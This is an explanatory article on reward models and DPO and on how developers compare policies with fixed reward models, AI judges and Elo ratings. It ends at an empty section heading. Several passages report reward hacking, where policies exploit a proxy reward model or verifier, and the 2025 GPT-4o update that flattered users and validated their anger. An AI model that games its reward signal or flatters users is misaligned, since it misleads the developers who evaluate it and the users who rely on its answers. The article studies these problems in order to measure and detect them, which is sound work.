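# Using a fixed reward model to compare and evaluate policies

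## Policies, reward models and two ways of learning an objective

A reward model is a neural network that assigns a number to an AI system's output, as an estimate of how much people would approve of it. Developers of language models use reward models mainly in training. The language model generates text, the reward model scores it, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring text more likely. A reward model with frozen parameters can also evaluate systems it had no part in training, so developers can use it to rank two versions of a chatbot or track one version through a long training run. Since 2023, though, many developers have trained language models on human preferences without building a reward model, most often with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which leaves them without one to use for evaluation. How those developers should compare their models, and how far other developers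 can trust the reward models they have, depends on what a reward model learns.

### Policies and their scores

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect reward. A policy is a function that maps each state of the environment to a probability distribution over actions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a thermostat. The state is the room's temperature, the actions are turning the heater on or off, and the policy is the rule for choosing between them. The reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise.

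A language model is also a policy. The state is a prompt x, the action is an entire response y, and the model's parameters determine π(y|x), the probability of response y given prompt x. In the standard setup, a response doesn't affect which prompt comes next, so each episode is one prompt and one response. Developers save copies of the parameters during training, and each copy, called a checkpoint, is a separate policy.

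To score a policy is to compute the average reward of its own outputs:

J(π) = average over prompts x of [ average over responses y sampled from π(·|x) of r(x, y) ]

Researchers can't sum over every possible response, so they fix a list of prompts, sample a response to each, and average the rewards. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), a study of policies trained against reward models, does this every 10 training steps with the same 500 prompts. Each policy still gets its score from its own 500 responses, and a policy late in training may produce text unlike anything that existed when researchers built the reward function.

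The reward function r can be written in one line of code for the thermostat, but not for a good answer to a frightened question about a rash. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. A designer could write a function of the robot's sensors that roughly captures the task, but optimizing it will often produce behavior that scores well but isn't what the designer wanted. Having a person score everything the robot does is also impractical, because reinforcement learning needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience.

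When the goal is human approval, developers see the true reward only through a limited number of human judgments. The idea of a single true reward is also somewhat idealized, because people's judgments differ. In OpenAI's InstructGPT project, which trained GPT-3 to follow instructions, the people who labeled the training data agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022).

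### Learning a reward from comparisons

Christiano and colleagues asked people for comparisons because, in some domains, people find it easier to compare two things than to score them. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips from a simulated robot or an Atari game and picked the better one. Each choice took three to five seconds, and the system needed feedback on less than 1% of its interactions. The InstructGPT labelers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs.

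Turning choices into numbers takes a statistical assumption, and nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, a relative of the Elo system for rating chess players. It posits a hidden score for each response and makes the outcome of a comparison depend on the gap between the two scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / [ exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂) ] = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

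Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. With a reward gap of 0, each response has a 50% chance of winning. The higher-reward response wins 73% of the time with a gap of 1 and 95% with a gap of 3. To train a reward model, developers adjust its parameters to minimize −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ) over all pairs in the data, where y_w is the response that won and y_l the one that lost. This is ordinary logistic regression on differences in reward.

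Only the differences matter, and that has an awkward consequence. Take any function f(x) that depends on the prompt alone and define a new reward r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + f(x). Then

r′(x, y₁) − r′(x, y₂) = r(x, y₁) + f(x) − r(x, y₂) − f(x) = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)

so r′ predicts exactly the same choices as r. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, states this as a formal proposition. Suppose someone adds 100 to the reward of every answer to a question about sourdough and subtracts 7 from every answer to a question about tax law. The altered model fits the preference data precisely as well as the original. If a reward model gives 4.1 to an answer about bread and −2 to an answer about tax, it doesn't follow that the first answer is better, because no labeler ever compared the two. Pairwise preferences fix the reward only up to one free constant per prompt.

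Developers therefore choose a zero by convention. The InstructGPT team shifted its reward model's scores so that responses written by labelers averaged 0. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) shifted each reward model's scores so that the starting policy scored 0. Each shift adds the same number to every score, so it doesn't remove the separate constants for separate prompts.

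When one frozen reward model scores both policies on the same prompts, the average of f(x) is added to both scores and cancels in the difference, so J(π₁) − J(π₂) is the same under r and r′. The cancellation fails if each policy has its own reward function, because there is no reason to expect the two unknown functions f₁ and f₂ to be equal.

The Bradley–Terry model is also only an approximation of how people choose, and sometimes a poor one. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists the ways it fails. People's preferences can be cyclic, with A over B, B over C and C over A, and no assignment of scores can reproduce that because r(A) would have to be greater than itself. Different labelers also want different things, and pairwise choices alone can't recover the mixture of preferences behind them. Recovering it would require labelers to rank three or more responses at a time. Christiano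 and colleagues addressed a smaller problem by assuming that a person answers at random 10% of the time, because the formula otherwise treats a mistake on an obvious case as almost impossible.

### The first route: fit a reward model, then optimize against it

Once a reward model exists, the obvious plan is to train the policy to maximize J(π). This tends to go wrong, because the reward model is accurate only on text resembling its training data, and hard optimization moves the policy toward text on which the model's errors happen to inflate the score. So developers add a penalty for straying:

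maximize over π: average of r(x, y) − β · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) )

Training starts from the reference policy π_ref. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over responses sampled from π, of log[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as π puts more probability on responses that were rare under π_ref. The coefficient β sets the strength of the KL penalty, so a smaller β leaves the policy freer to move away from π_ref in pursuit of reward. Practitioners call the total divergence they will allow a "KL budget". The penalty also helps keep the policy from collapsing onto a handful of high-scoring answers.

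InstructGPT is the standard example. The team first fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations, then trained a 6-billion-parameter reward model on rankings for 33,000 prompts. Finally, it ran reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts with no human labels, using the reward model for every score. An explicit reward model is economically appealing because it can replace labelers for any number of further judgments, at a tiny cost each.

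### The second route: solve for the reward

In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) started from the same objective and used its exact solution. The derivation takes four steps, all for a fixed prompt x.

With the KL term inside the average, the policy should maximize the average of r(x, y) − β log[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] over y sampled from π.

Dividing the objective by −β turns it into a quantity the policy should minimize, the average of log[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] − r(x, y)/β.

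Define Z(x) as the sum over all responses y of π_ref(y|x) exp( r(x, y)/β ), and use it to build a new distribution:

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

Dividing by Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives log π_r = log π_ref + r/β − log Z. Substituting this into the quantity from the second step leaves the average of log[ π(y|x) / π_r(y|x) ] − log Z(x).

The first part of that expression is the KL divergence from π to π_r, and the second part doesn't depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are the same. So the best policy is π_r, which we get by multiplying the reference policy's probability of each response by exp(r/β) and renormalizing.

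Solving the same equation for r gives

r(x, y) = β log[ π_r(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] + β log Z(x)

For example, suppose a forum post has only two possible summaries, a short one with reward 1 and a rambling one with reward 0, and the reference policy produces the short one 20% of the time. With β = 1, the weights are 0.2 × e ≈ 0.544 and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so Z ≈ 1.344 and the optimal policy produces the short summary about 40% of the time. With β = 0.5, it would do so about 65% of the time. The rewards can also be recovered from the two policies' probabilities. With β = 1, the log ratio of optimal to reference probability is log(0.405/0.2) ≈ 0.705 for the short summary and log(0.595/0.8) ≈ −0.295 for the rambling one. These differ by 1, the same as the gap in reward, and adding log Z ≈ 0.295 to each restores the original rewards of 1 and 0.

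Z(x) is the obstacle in all this, because for a real language model it is a sum over every text that could possibly answer the prompt. But Z(x) depends on the prompt alone, and a term that depends on the prompt alone is just what pairwise preferences can't detect. When Rafailov and colleagues put the expression for r into the Bradley–Terry formula, β log Z(x) appears on both sides of the difference and vanishes. What remains is a loss that contains only the probabilities of the policy and the reference:

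−log σ( β log[ π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ] − β log[ π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ] )

Developers can minimize this loss directly on the same pairs they would have used to fit a reward model, without a separate reward network or reinforcement learning. Lambert calls such methods direct alignment algorithms.

The quantity β log[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] is the policy's implicit reward, the reward function under which π would be the optimal policy for that π_ref and β. Rafailov and colleagues prove that for every reward function, there is one of this form that the preference model can't distinguish from it. The implicit reward takes little compute, since it needs only one probability from each of two models. But it describes the policy, and even a half-trained or badly trained policy has an implicit reward, which needn't match the preferences in the training data. It also changes with every update to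 the policy, whereas a frozen reward model stays the same across checkpoints.

Both routes remain in use. Lambert's *Direct Alignment Algorithms* lists Zephyr, Llama 3 Instruct and Tülu 3 among the models trained with DPO or its variants, and recommends that most practitioners start with such methods. Elsewhere in the same textbook, Lambert judges that reinforcement learning continues to win out despite its cost. The two routes can also be combined. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies with the DPO loss, but took the preferences from a separate judge model that picked the better of two fresh responses at each step. Such a run uses the second route's loss but still provides a judge that can be reused.

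### Proxy, gold and held-out models

When an experiment uses several reward models, researchers name them by role. The proxy is the model they optimize the policy against, and it is an imperfect stand-in for the gold standard. The gold standard supplies the pairwise preference labels used to train the proxy, and its score for the final policy counts as the truth. A held-out reward model scores the final policy but plays no part in training it.

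Gao and colleagues used a fixed reward model in place of human labelers because human labels cost too much in the quantities they needed. They chose InstructGPT's reward model of 6 billion parameters as the gold model and treated its scores as the truth. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the labels, keeping a tenth of the pairs for validation. They could then optimize a policy against a proxy and score the result with the gold model at any point. Christiano and colleagues had done something similar in 2017, when they replaced the human in some runs with a program that always chose the clip with the higher game score.

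Calling a reward model "gold" describes its role in an experiment, not its quality. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses a publicly available reward model as gold for its smaller policies and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Nano for its larger ones, on the grounds that the gold model has to be more capable than the proxy. Raychev and colleagues trained their own gold model on votes for stories on Reddit, and it agreed with those votes on 79% of held-out validation pairs. They treat it as a learned reference and don't claim that it measures writing quality.

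The only requirement for a held-out model is that it was not used to train the policies it scores. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains its policies with one verifier, then re-scores the same responses with a panel of three frontier models from different companies, taking their unanimous judgment as the reference. If a policy's score rises under the verifier but not under the panel, the policy has probably learned to exploit the verifier.

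### Three answers to one question

One way to compare two policies is to score both with the same fixed reward model. The InstructGPT paper did this to select checkpoints of rival models it had fine-tuned on public datasets, choosing whichever checkpoint its reward model scored highest. A second way is to collect new judgments of the outputs, from people or from a strong language model, and report a win rate. The InstructGPT paper used human preference as its main measure, and labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to GPT-3's 85% of the time. A third way is to infer the objective from the policies themselves, through their implicit rewards, which requires no outside judge.

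Rafailov and colleagues evaluated policies in two ways in one paper. For movie reviews, they used a sentiment classifier as the known reward and plotted average reward against KL divergence. For summaries and dialogue, they had no known reward, so they asked GPT-4 which response was better.

The three answers part on four points:

- **A common scale.** Each implicit reward depends on its own policy, its own reference and its own β, with an unknown constant for every prompt, so it is unclear whether a value of 2 from one policy means the same as a value of 2 from another.
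- **Ranking after optimization.** A fixed reward model may order policies correctly at first and then incorrectly, once training has carried their outputs away from the text on which it learned.
- **Gold models and people.** Most of the measurements of overoptimization, the stage at which the proxy score goes on rising while true quality falls, come from experiments in which a gold model plays the human, and the findings are only as useful as that substitution.
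- **Logged data.** A company may hold a year of responses from an old policy and want to know how a new one would have done. An explicit reward model can score the old responses; whether the company can get an estimate without one is a harder matter.

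## The case for scoring every policy with one fixed reward model

Suppose a team has saved forty checkpoints from three training runs, two by reinforcement learning and one by DPO, and can release only one. The team can sample responses to the same prompts from all forty, score every response with one fixed reward model and compare the average scores. The reward model takes only text as input, so it can score every policy on the same scale, regardless of training method or developer.

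Head-to-head judging doesn't scale as well as scoring with a fixed reward model. Forty checkpoints make 780 pairs, so judging every pair on 1,000 prompts takes 780,000 judgments, against 40,000 reward scores. The team could reduce the number of judgments by comparing each checkpoint only with a common baseline, but two checkpoints that both beat the baseline 80% of the time may not win equally often against each other. With a fixed reward model, adding a forty-first checkpoint requires only 1,000 more scores, and the old ones remain valid.

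Lambert made the wider argument in Interconnects' *Why reward models are key for alignment* in early 2024, as DPO was spreading. Developers have to prompt a judge model and trust what it writes, whereas a reward model needs no prompt and returns one number for any text, including text a researcher writes to test for bias. Because the score is graded, it can also show when one text is only slightly better than another. Lambert mostly argued for studying reward models rather than showing that they work, and predicted that judge models would do at least as well in the long run.

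Policies can be compared on a common scale only if that scale stays fixed. *From Weak Task Specifications to Scientific Extraction Agents* (2026) describes agents that pull structured records out of scientific documents, trained under a grading rubric that changed every round. Scores from different rounds therefore measured different things. To choose a checkpoint, the researchers froze the final rubric and used it to rescore every saved checkpoint on held-out documents.

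### Turning responses into a score

The team evaluates every policy on the same prompts, none of which appear in the training data, and with the same settings for generating responses, such as the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026), which trains several models side by side, instead evaluates each model at its own current temperature. That is defensible if the temperature will be deployed with the model, but two copies with identical parameters can then get different scores.

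If a length limit cuts off one checkpoint's answers more often than another's, the average scores can also shift for reasons that have little to do with the quality of the writing. Lambert fed a sentence to an off-the-shelf reward model one word at a time. "I love to walk the dog" scored 2.305, adding a comma and "what" lowered the score to −0.201, and two more words raised it to 2.377.

Write m(π) for a policy's average score on the fixed prompts. Raw averages are hard to read, so researchers recentre and rescale them. One convention takes both constants from the initial policy π₀:

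s(π) = [ m(π) − m(π₀) ] / SD₀

Here SD₀ is the standard deviation of the initial policy's scores. A checkpoint with s = 0.8 scores, on average, 0.8 SD₀ above the initial policy. Gao and colleagues similarly set the initial policy's average to 0 and scaled the gold model's scores to unit variance. They also rescaled each proxy's scores to match the gold model's graded preferences on a validation set, because they had trained the proxies on all-or-nothing labels, which don't show how close each comparison was.

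Subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation can't change the ranking, provided that every policy gets the same two constants. Say two policies have average raw rewards of 2.0 and 2.3, and the initial policy has an average of 1.1 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The standardized scores are 0.6 and 0.8. If an analyst instead divides by each policy's own standard deviation, say 1.0 for the first and 2.0 for the second, the scores become 0.9 and 0.6. The order flips only because the second policy's rewards vary more.

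### How small a difference the scores can detect

Now take two checkpoints, A and B, and score both on the same 1,000 prompts. For each prompt, subtract B's score from A's. Suppose these differences average 0.12, with a standard deviation of 1.0. Then

standard error = 1.0 / √1000 ≈ 0.032

z = 0.12 / 0.032 ≈ 3.8

If the checkpoints had the same expected score under the reward model, a gap this large would occur in fewer than 1 in 5,000 repeated comparisons. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 0.06 to 0.18.

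Much of the precision in this comparison comes from pairing the scores by prompt. Suppose each checkpoint's scores have a standard deviation of 1.5, because some prompts get high scores whichever policy answers them. If the team had scored A on one list of 1,000 prompts and B on a different list, the standard error would be √(1.5²/1000 + 1.5²/1000) ≈ 0.067 and z only about 1.8. Preference data determine the rewards for each prompt only up to an added constant, and pairing also cancels that constant.

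The team could instead count the prompts on which A outscores B. If the differences follow a normal distribution, A wins on about 54.8% of them. The standard error of a proportion near one half is √(0.25/1000) ≈ 0.0158, so z = 0.048/0.0158 ≈ 3.0. Because z grows with the square root of the number of prompts, matching the first test's z of 3.8 takes (3.8/3.0)² ≈ 1.6 times as many, or roughly 1,570. For small gaps between normally distributed scores, this ratio is about π/2, because counting wins ignores the size of each difference. Counting wins can be the more sensitive test when a few prompts produce enormous differences, which make the mean noisy but barely affect the count.

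All of this concerns precision, not validity. The standard error estimates how far the average would move if the team drew another 1,000 prompts of the same kind, but it doesn't measure whether the reward model is right. Suppose A writes longer answers, and the reward model adds about 0.12 for the extra length. Scoring a million prompts would shrink the standard error to 0.001, but the team would only be measuring that length bonus more precisely.

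*ThinkBit* (2026), a study of compressed language models, applies the paired method to real checkpoints, using correct answers to math problems instead of reward scores. It samples four answers to each of 313 problems and runs a sign-flip test, which randomly reverses the signs of the per-problem differences to see how large an average difference chance alone would produce. It keeps the more accurate checkpoint if the p-value is below 0.05 and the smaller one otherwise. In one comparison, a checkpoint with 28.8% accuracy was clearly more accurate than one with 22.5%. In another, the accuracies were 28.8% and 27.6%, which gave p = 0.37, so the study chose the smaller model. Results on a separate set of 500 problems agreed with all seven decisions.

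### Reward at equal distance from the reference

Average reward alone also doesn't show how far a policy moved from the reference policy to get it. The training objective subtracts β times the KL divergence from the reference policy, so a fair comparison needs both reward and KL. The team can estimate KL from the responses it has already sampled and plot each checkpoint's reward against its KL. A method's frontier is the highest reward it reaches at each level of KL.

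One checkpoint might have a reward of 0.90 at a KL of 4, and another a reward of 0.95 at a KL of 10. With β = 0.05, the first has the higher objective, 0.70 against 0.45. With β = 0.005, the second does, 0.90 against 0.88. A plot of reward against KL lets readers compare the checkpoints at any β, while a single ranking doesn't show how the order depends on β.

Rafailov and colleagues used such a plot for their cleanest test of DPO. They trained a fine-tuned GPT-2 model to continue the openings of movie reviews in a positive tone, with preference labels from a sentiment classifier. They compared DPO with several other methods, including proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm for this work. Their 22 training runs included PPO with target KLs of 3, 6, 9 and 12, and DPO with values of β from 0.05 to 5. Every 100 steps until convergence, they measured each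 policy's average reward and its KL on test prompts. DPO reached the highest reward at every level of KL, beating even the PPO runs trained directly on the classifier's scores.

The researchers could draw that frontier only because the classifier was the true reward by construction. This is slightly awkward for anyone who reads the DPO paper as a reason to do without reward functions, because the researchers needed one to show how well the training had worked, even though DPO didn't need one for the training itself.

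Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare the amount of optimization across methods. For best-of-n sampling, the KL is log n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing the best of 1,000 responses gives a KL of only about 5.9, while reinforcement learning uses far more KL to get similar gains. Some changes to a policy raise KL without affecting reward, and a tiny, targeted change can alter behavior a great deal. A reward–KL frontier can therefore show which method gains more reward per unit of KL, which matters if the developer wants to keep KL low, but not which policy has exploited the reward model's weaknesses more.

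### Llama 2

Meta's Llama 2 is an early and unusually well-documented case of a developer relying on reward scores. *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes five successive versions of the chat model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), named RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. In each round, the team chose among several ablations, which are variants that differ in one ingredient. To save money and time, it first compared them using the scores of its latest reward models, and it used human evaluators for the major versions.

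The team used two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, which could disagree sharply. An answer explaining how a Ponzi scheme works scored 0.98 for helpfulness and 0.21 for safety. For training, the team had to write a rule to combine them, which used the safety score on prompts tagged as risky or wherever that score fell below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. Someone therefore still has to decide what goes into a common scale.

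The team also had to justify averaging the scores of single responses, since the reward models had learned only from pairs. It asked three annotators to rate each answer in a test set on a seven-point scale, then plotted the average reward score against the rating, separately for helpfulness and safety. The scores were well calibrated with the ratings overall, which the team took as support for using reward to measure individual answers. This is evidence for the method, but it covers responses across the whole range of quality, while choosing between ablations requires separating policies whose answers are nearly equal in quality.

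The reward models were weakest when two answers were close in quality. On the team's own test set, the helpfulness model agreed with annotators on 80.7% of pairs in which one answer was significantly better, but on only 54.7% when the difference was negligible. A fixed reward model can still compare policies because errors on single pairs average out over hundreds of prompts, as long as the errors don't depend on which policy wrote the answer.

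Touvron and colleagues knew the risk and cited Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. As a check, they also scored their models with a more general reward model, trained on a range of open-source preference data, and saw no divergence between the two sets of scores. They guessed that frequent updates were helping, since each round they collected new preferences on the latest model's outputs and retrained the reward models. Because the reward model changed each round, its scores were comparable only within a round, and comparing V1 with V5 requires scoring both with the same version.

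Llama 2's own reward models put its win rate against ChatGPT above 50% on both safety and helpfulness after V3, using 1,586 safety prompts and 584 helpfulness prompts. The team warned that these reward models might favor their own policy, so it also used GPT-4 as a judge. Llama 2's lead was smaller with GPT-4, but the final version still won more than 60% of the time. When human raters compared the models on about 4,000 helpfulness prompts, the largest Llama 2 model won 36%, tied 31.5% and lost 32.5%. The reward models, which were closest to the training process, gave Llama 2 the most favorable results, though the choice of judge doesn't explain the whole gap because the prompts also differed.

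By reading the outputs, the team also found that V3 was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poetry, which the averages had not shown because they measured overall quality, and the models were still improving overall. The team had been training each version only on samples from the one before, and fixed the problem by including the best samples from all previous rounds.

### How developers choose checkpoints now

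In work from 2025 and 2026, the simple procedure is still used mainly in research papers. *What should post-training optimize?* (2026) uses something close to the textbook version. Every 25 training steps, the researchers sample 32 responses to each of 128 fixed prompts, score them all with a reward model, and average the top 10 scores for each prompt. They keep the checkpoint with the highest result. They average only the top 10 because the policies are meant for best-of-n use, where a policy that occasionally gives excellent responses can beat one that consistently gives decent ones.

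The team reports final results on separate held-out prompts to avoid selection bias. Suppose twenty checkpoints are equally good and each average carries an independent error of 0.032, as in the worked example. The checkpoint with the highest score will appear about 0.06 better than it is, because the team picked the one whose error raised its score the most. Scoring that checkpoint on fresh prompts removes the bias.

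Testing on new questions doesn't remove the scorer's bias. *PragReST* (2026), on teaching models to understand implied meaning, selects checkpoints on a fixed set of new questions, using the same judge and scoring formula that supplied the training reward. A policy that had memorized its training questions would score badly on that set, but one that had learned to exploit the judge would score well. This is less of a concern when the scorer is a rule that checks a math answer, as for many tasks in *Nemotron*, the training blend used in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*.

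*Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) avoids even a validation run by scoring each checkpoint by the average reward on the hardest few percent of the training samples from the steps just before it. But the checkpoints are then scored on different prompts, so the comparison loses the benefit of pairing.

Developers who train with DPO can use an off-the-shelf reward model to evaluate their policies. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) uses three, which the researchers class as weak, strong and safety-aligned, to estimate win rates for policies trained with online DPO. Developers can also use a fixed scorer to compare policies from different training methods. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) follows a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model through 16 checkpoints, from supervised fine-tuning through DPO to reinforcement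 learning with automatically checkable rewards. GPT-4o scored all 16 on the same 76 tasks, and Gemini 2.0 Flash then rescored the stored responses as a second judge.

Reports on released models rely more on benchmarks. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) plots benchmark performance throughout reinforcement learning. *Olmo 3* (2025) uses one suite of long-document tests to guide decisions and holds out another for the final checkpoints. For the long-document stage of its 32-billion-parameter base model, it averages the parameters of the last three checkpoints instead of picking one.

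*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a longer sequence of tests at Microsoft. The team tests a checkpoint every 100 training steps on 19 cases, and an AI judge marks each answer pass or fail. If step 400 does well, the team may test every tenth step from 350 to 450. Promising checkpoints go on to four larger benchmarks, then to human evaluation studies and use by colleagues in their own work, and finally to randomized experiments with real users. The team drew the 19 cases from failures found in internal testing, after it noticed the model inserting code in the wrong place, an error that its benchmarks and online experiments had missed.

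Sometimes the scores are too close to show which policy is best. *Paritok-4B* (2026), a paper on a model that compresses context for coding agents, compared the model's last five checkpoints on 100 held-out examples and found them within 3 points of each other on its accuracy measure. The released checkpoint was step 2,000, the only one that passed all four tests on real workloads, but the paper acknowledges that a reader going by the published numbers would choose step 2,200.

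At OpenAI, by contrast, the metrics agreed but were misleading. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update to GPT-4o, released on April 25, 2025, made the model flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. The company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, but some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway and began rolling it back three days later. It has since committed to blocking launches on qualitative evidence even when the metrics look good.

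## The case for comparing outputs directly with human or AI judges

The expert testers who had doubts about the GPT-4o update were reacting directly to its answers, not to a reward score. Developers want a policy whose answers people prefer, and a reward model only predicts that preference from older comparisons between other answers. A judge can instead read the current policy's answer next to a rival's and pick one, regardless of how developers trained either policy.

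People are slow and expensive, so the judge is often another language model with a prompt that describes what to look for. Changing the criteria then only requires editing the prompt. To test their summarizers, which were trained on Reddit posts, on newspaper articles, Rafailov and colleagues replaced "forum post" with "news article" in GPT-4's instructions. GPT-4 preferred the DPO policy's summaries to the reference summaries 36% of the time, against 26% for the PPO policy. A reward model trained on summaries of forum posts would have been unreliable on news articles.

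Researchers can also give a judge more information about the outputs. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (Chi, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) studied 6,858 pairs of AI-built websites and apps that users of the Arena platform had voted on. An AI judge that read only the code agreed with the users' votes 65.6% of the time. Agreement rose to 69.1% when an AI agent first clicked through each site or app and recorded what happened.

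### Win rates

The simplest measure compares every policy with one fixed baseline:

W(π) = average over prompts x of P( judge prefers π's answer to the baseline's answer | x )

For a single human verdict, P is 0 or 1. For an AI judge, it can be a fraction. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) took this fraction from the probabilities that the judge assigned to naming each answer. AI judges tend to favor an answer based on whether it comes first or second, so the researchers presented each pair in both orders and averaged the results.

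A policy can be compared with a rival policy or with a set of stored answers. Rafailov and colleagues did both. Against human-written summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 gave DPO a win rate of about 61% and PPO 57%. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, these win rates predict how the two policies compare head to head. The difference in log-odds is log(0.61/0.39) − log(0.57/0.43) ≈ 0.165, and σ(0.165) ≈ 0.54, so DPO should beat PPO about 54% of the time. GPT-4 did prefer DPO 54% of the time in a direct comparison, though at a slightly different sampling temperature. Human judges preferred it 58% of the time.

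A badly chosen baseline increases the number of prompts needed to tell two policies apart. Suppose one policy's true score is 0.2 higher than another's. Their win rates might be 55% and 50% against an evenly matched baseline, but 95.9% and 95% against a weak one. Detecting the gap would take five or six times as many prompts with the weak baseline.

### Elo and Bradley–Terry ratings

With many policies, researchers usually turn the match results into ratings. In the Elo system, the chance that A beats B depends on the gap between their ratings:

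P(A beats B) = 1 / ( 1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400) )

A rating gap of 50 points means a 57% win rate, 100 points means 64% and 400 points means 91%. The original chess procedure updates ratings after each match. *UniCBE* (2025) gives the update as R_A′ = R_A + K(S_A − E_A), where S_A is the result, E_A is the expected result from the formula above, and K is the step size. With K = 32, a win over an equal opponent adds 16 points. Recent matches count for more than old ones, so the same results in a different order give different ratings, a weakness that *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) notes.

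Leaderboards therefore tend to fit a Bradley–Terry model to all the matches at once, with one score per policy instead of one per response. An Elo gap is the gap in Bradley–Terry scores multiplied by about 174. *SciArena* (2025), a platform for comparing answers to scientific questions, counts every vote twice to split each tie into one win for each side. It refits the model on 100 random resamples of the votes to get confidence intervals. The zero point is arbitrary, and *The Token Games* (2026) sets it by giving the alphabetically first model a rating of 1,000.

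The arbitrary zero is harmless, but the gap between two policies' ratings can also depend on which other policies are in the pool. Suppose policies A and B each win half of their matches against each other, but A beats a third policy, C, 80% of the time and B beats C only 60% of the time. No set of Bradley–Terry ratings can match all three results. With equal numbers of matches between each pair, the best fit puts A about 50 points above B. If C is replaced with a policy D that B beats 80% of the time and A beats 60% of the time, the best fit puts B about 50 points above A, even though A and B still tie with each other. Xu and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern among real models. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o tied at 50%, but GPT-4 Turbo beat Claude 3 Opus 72% of the time and GPT-4o beat it 68% of the time.

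Ratings also depend on the judge. Suppose one judge picks the better policy's answer 64% of the time and a less attentive judge picks it 57% of the time. For the same two policies, the first judge's verdicts produce a gap of 100 Elo points and the second's a gap of 50. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) handles this by estimating a discrimination parameter for each judge along with the policies' scores. That corrects for inattentive judges but not for judges with different preferences, and AI judges do disagree. In *MindTailor* (2026), a study of emotional-support chatbots, pairs of AI judges gave the same verdict on 66% to 76% of comparisons, counting ties as a verdict. Elo ratings of 1,200 from two different judges therefore can't be treated as the same result, even if the two pools contain identical policies.

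### What the comparisons cost

Comparing every pair of twenty checkpoints on 1,000 prompts takes 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 passes over the prompts, while scoring the checkpoints with a fixed reward model takes 20. Showing an AI judge each pair in both orders doubles its number of calls.

| Method | Passes or pairings | Model calls |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reward model | 20 passes | 20,000 |
| One outside baseline | 20 pairings | 40,000 |
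| Swiss-style matching | 69 pairings | 138,000 |
| Every pair | 190 pairings | 380,000 |

A call to an AI judge also usually costs more than a call to a reward model, because the judge reads two answers and often writes out its reasons. Human judges would need more than 3,000 hours to cover all 190 pairings, even if they spent only a minute on each comparison and saw each pair of answers once.

Swiss-style matching comes from chess tournaments, which pair players with similar records. In Xu and colleagues' version, a new policy meets opponents close to its current estimated rating. The researchers refit the ratings after each match, and the next match narrows the estimate further, much like a binary search. Adding a policy to make a pool of M takes about log₂ M pairings, rounded up, instead of M − 1. Building a table of 20 policies, one at a time, takes 69 pairings.

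Using a single baseline requires even fewer comparisons, but the ranking then depends on which baseline is chosen. Xu and colleagues ranked 20 language models by their win rates against each of the 20 in turn. On average, 61% of the models held the same rank in any two lists, but only 20% held the same rank in all 20. Some of these changes must come from nearly tied models swapping places, which matters less if the team only wants to avoid a bad checkpoint. Swiss-style matching reproduced the human rankings on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, about as well as the full tournament did. It needs fewer matches because it uses the Bradley–Terry model to estimate the results of pairings that weren't run, so it can miss an upset between two policies that were never compared directly.

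### The human study in the DPO paper

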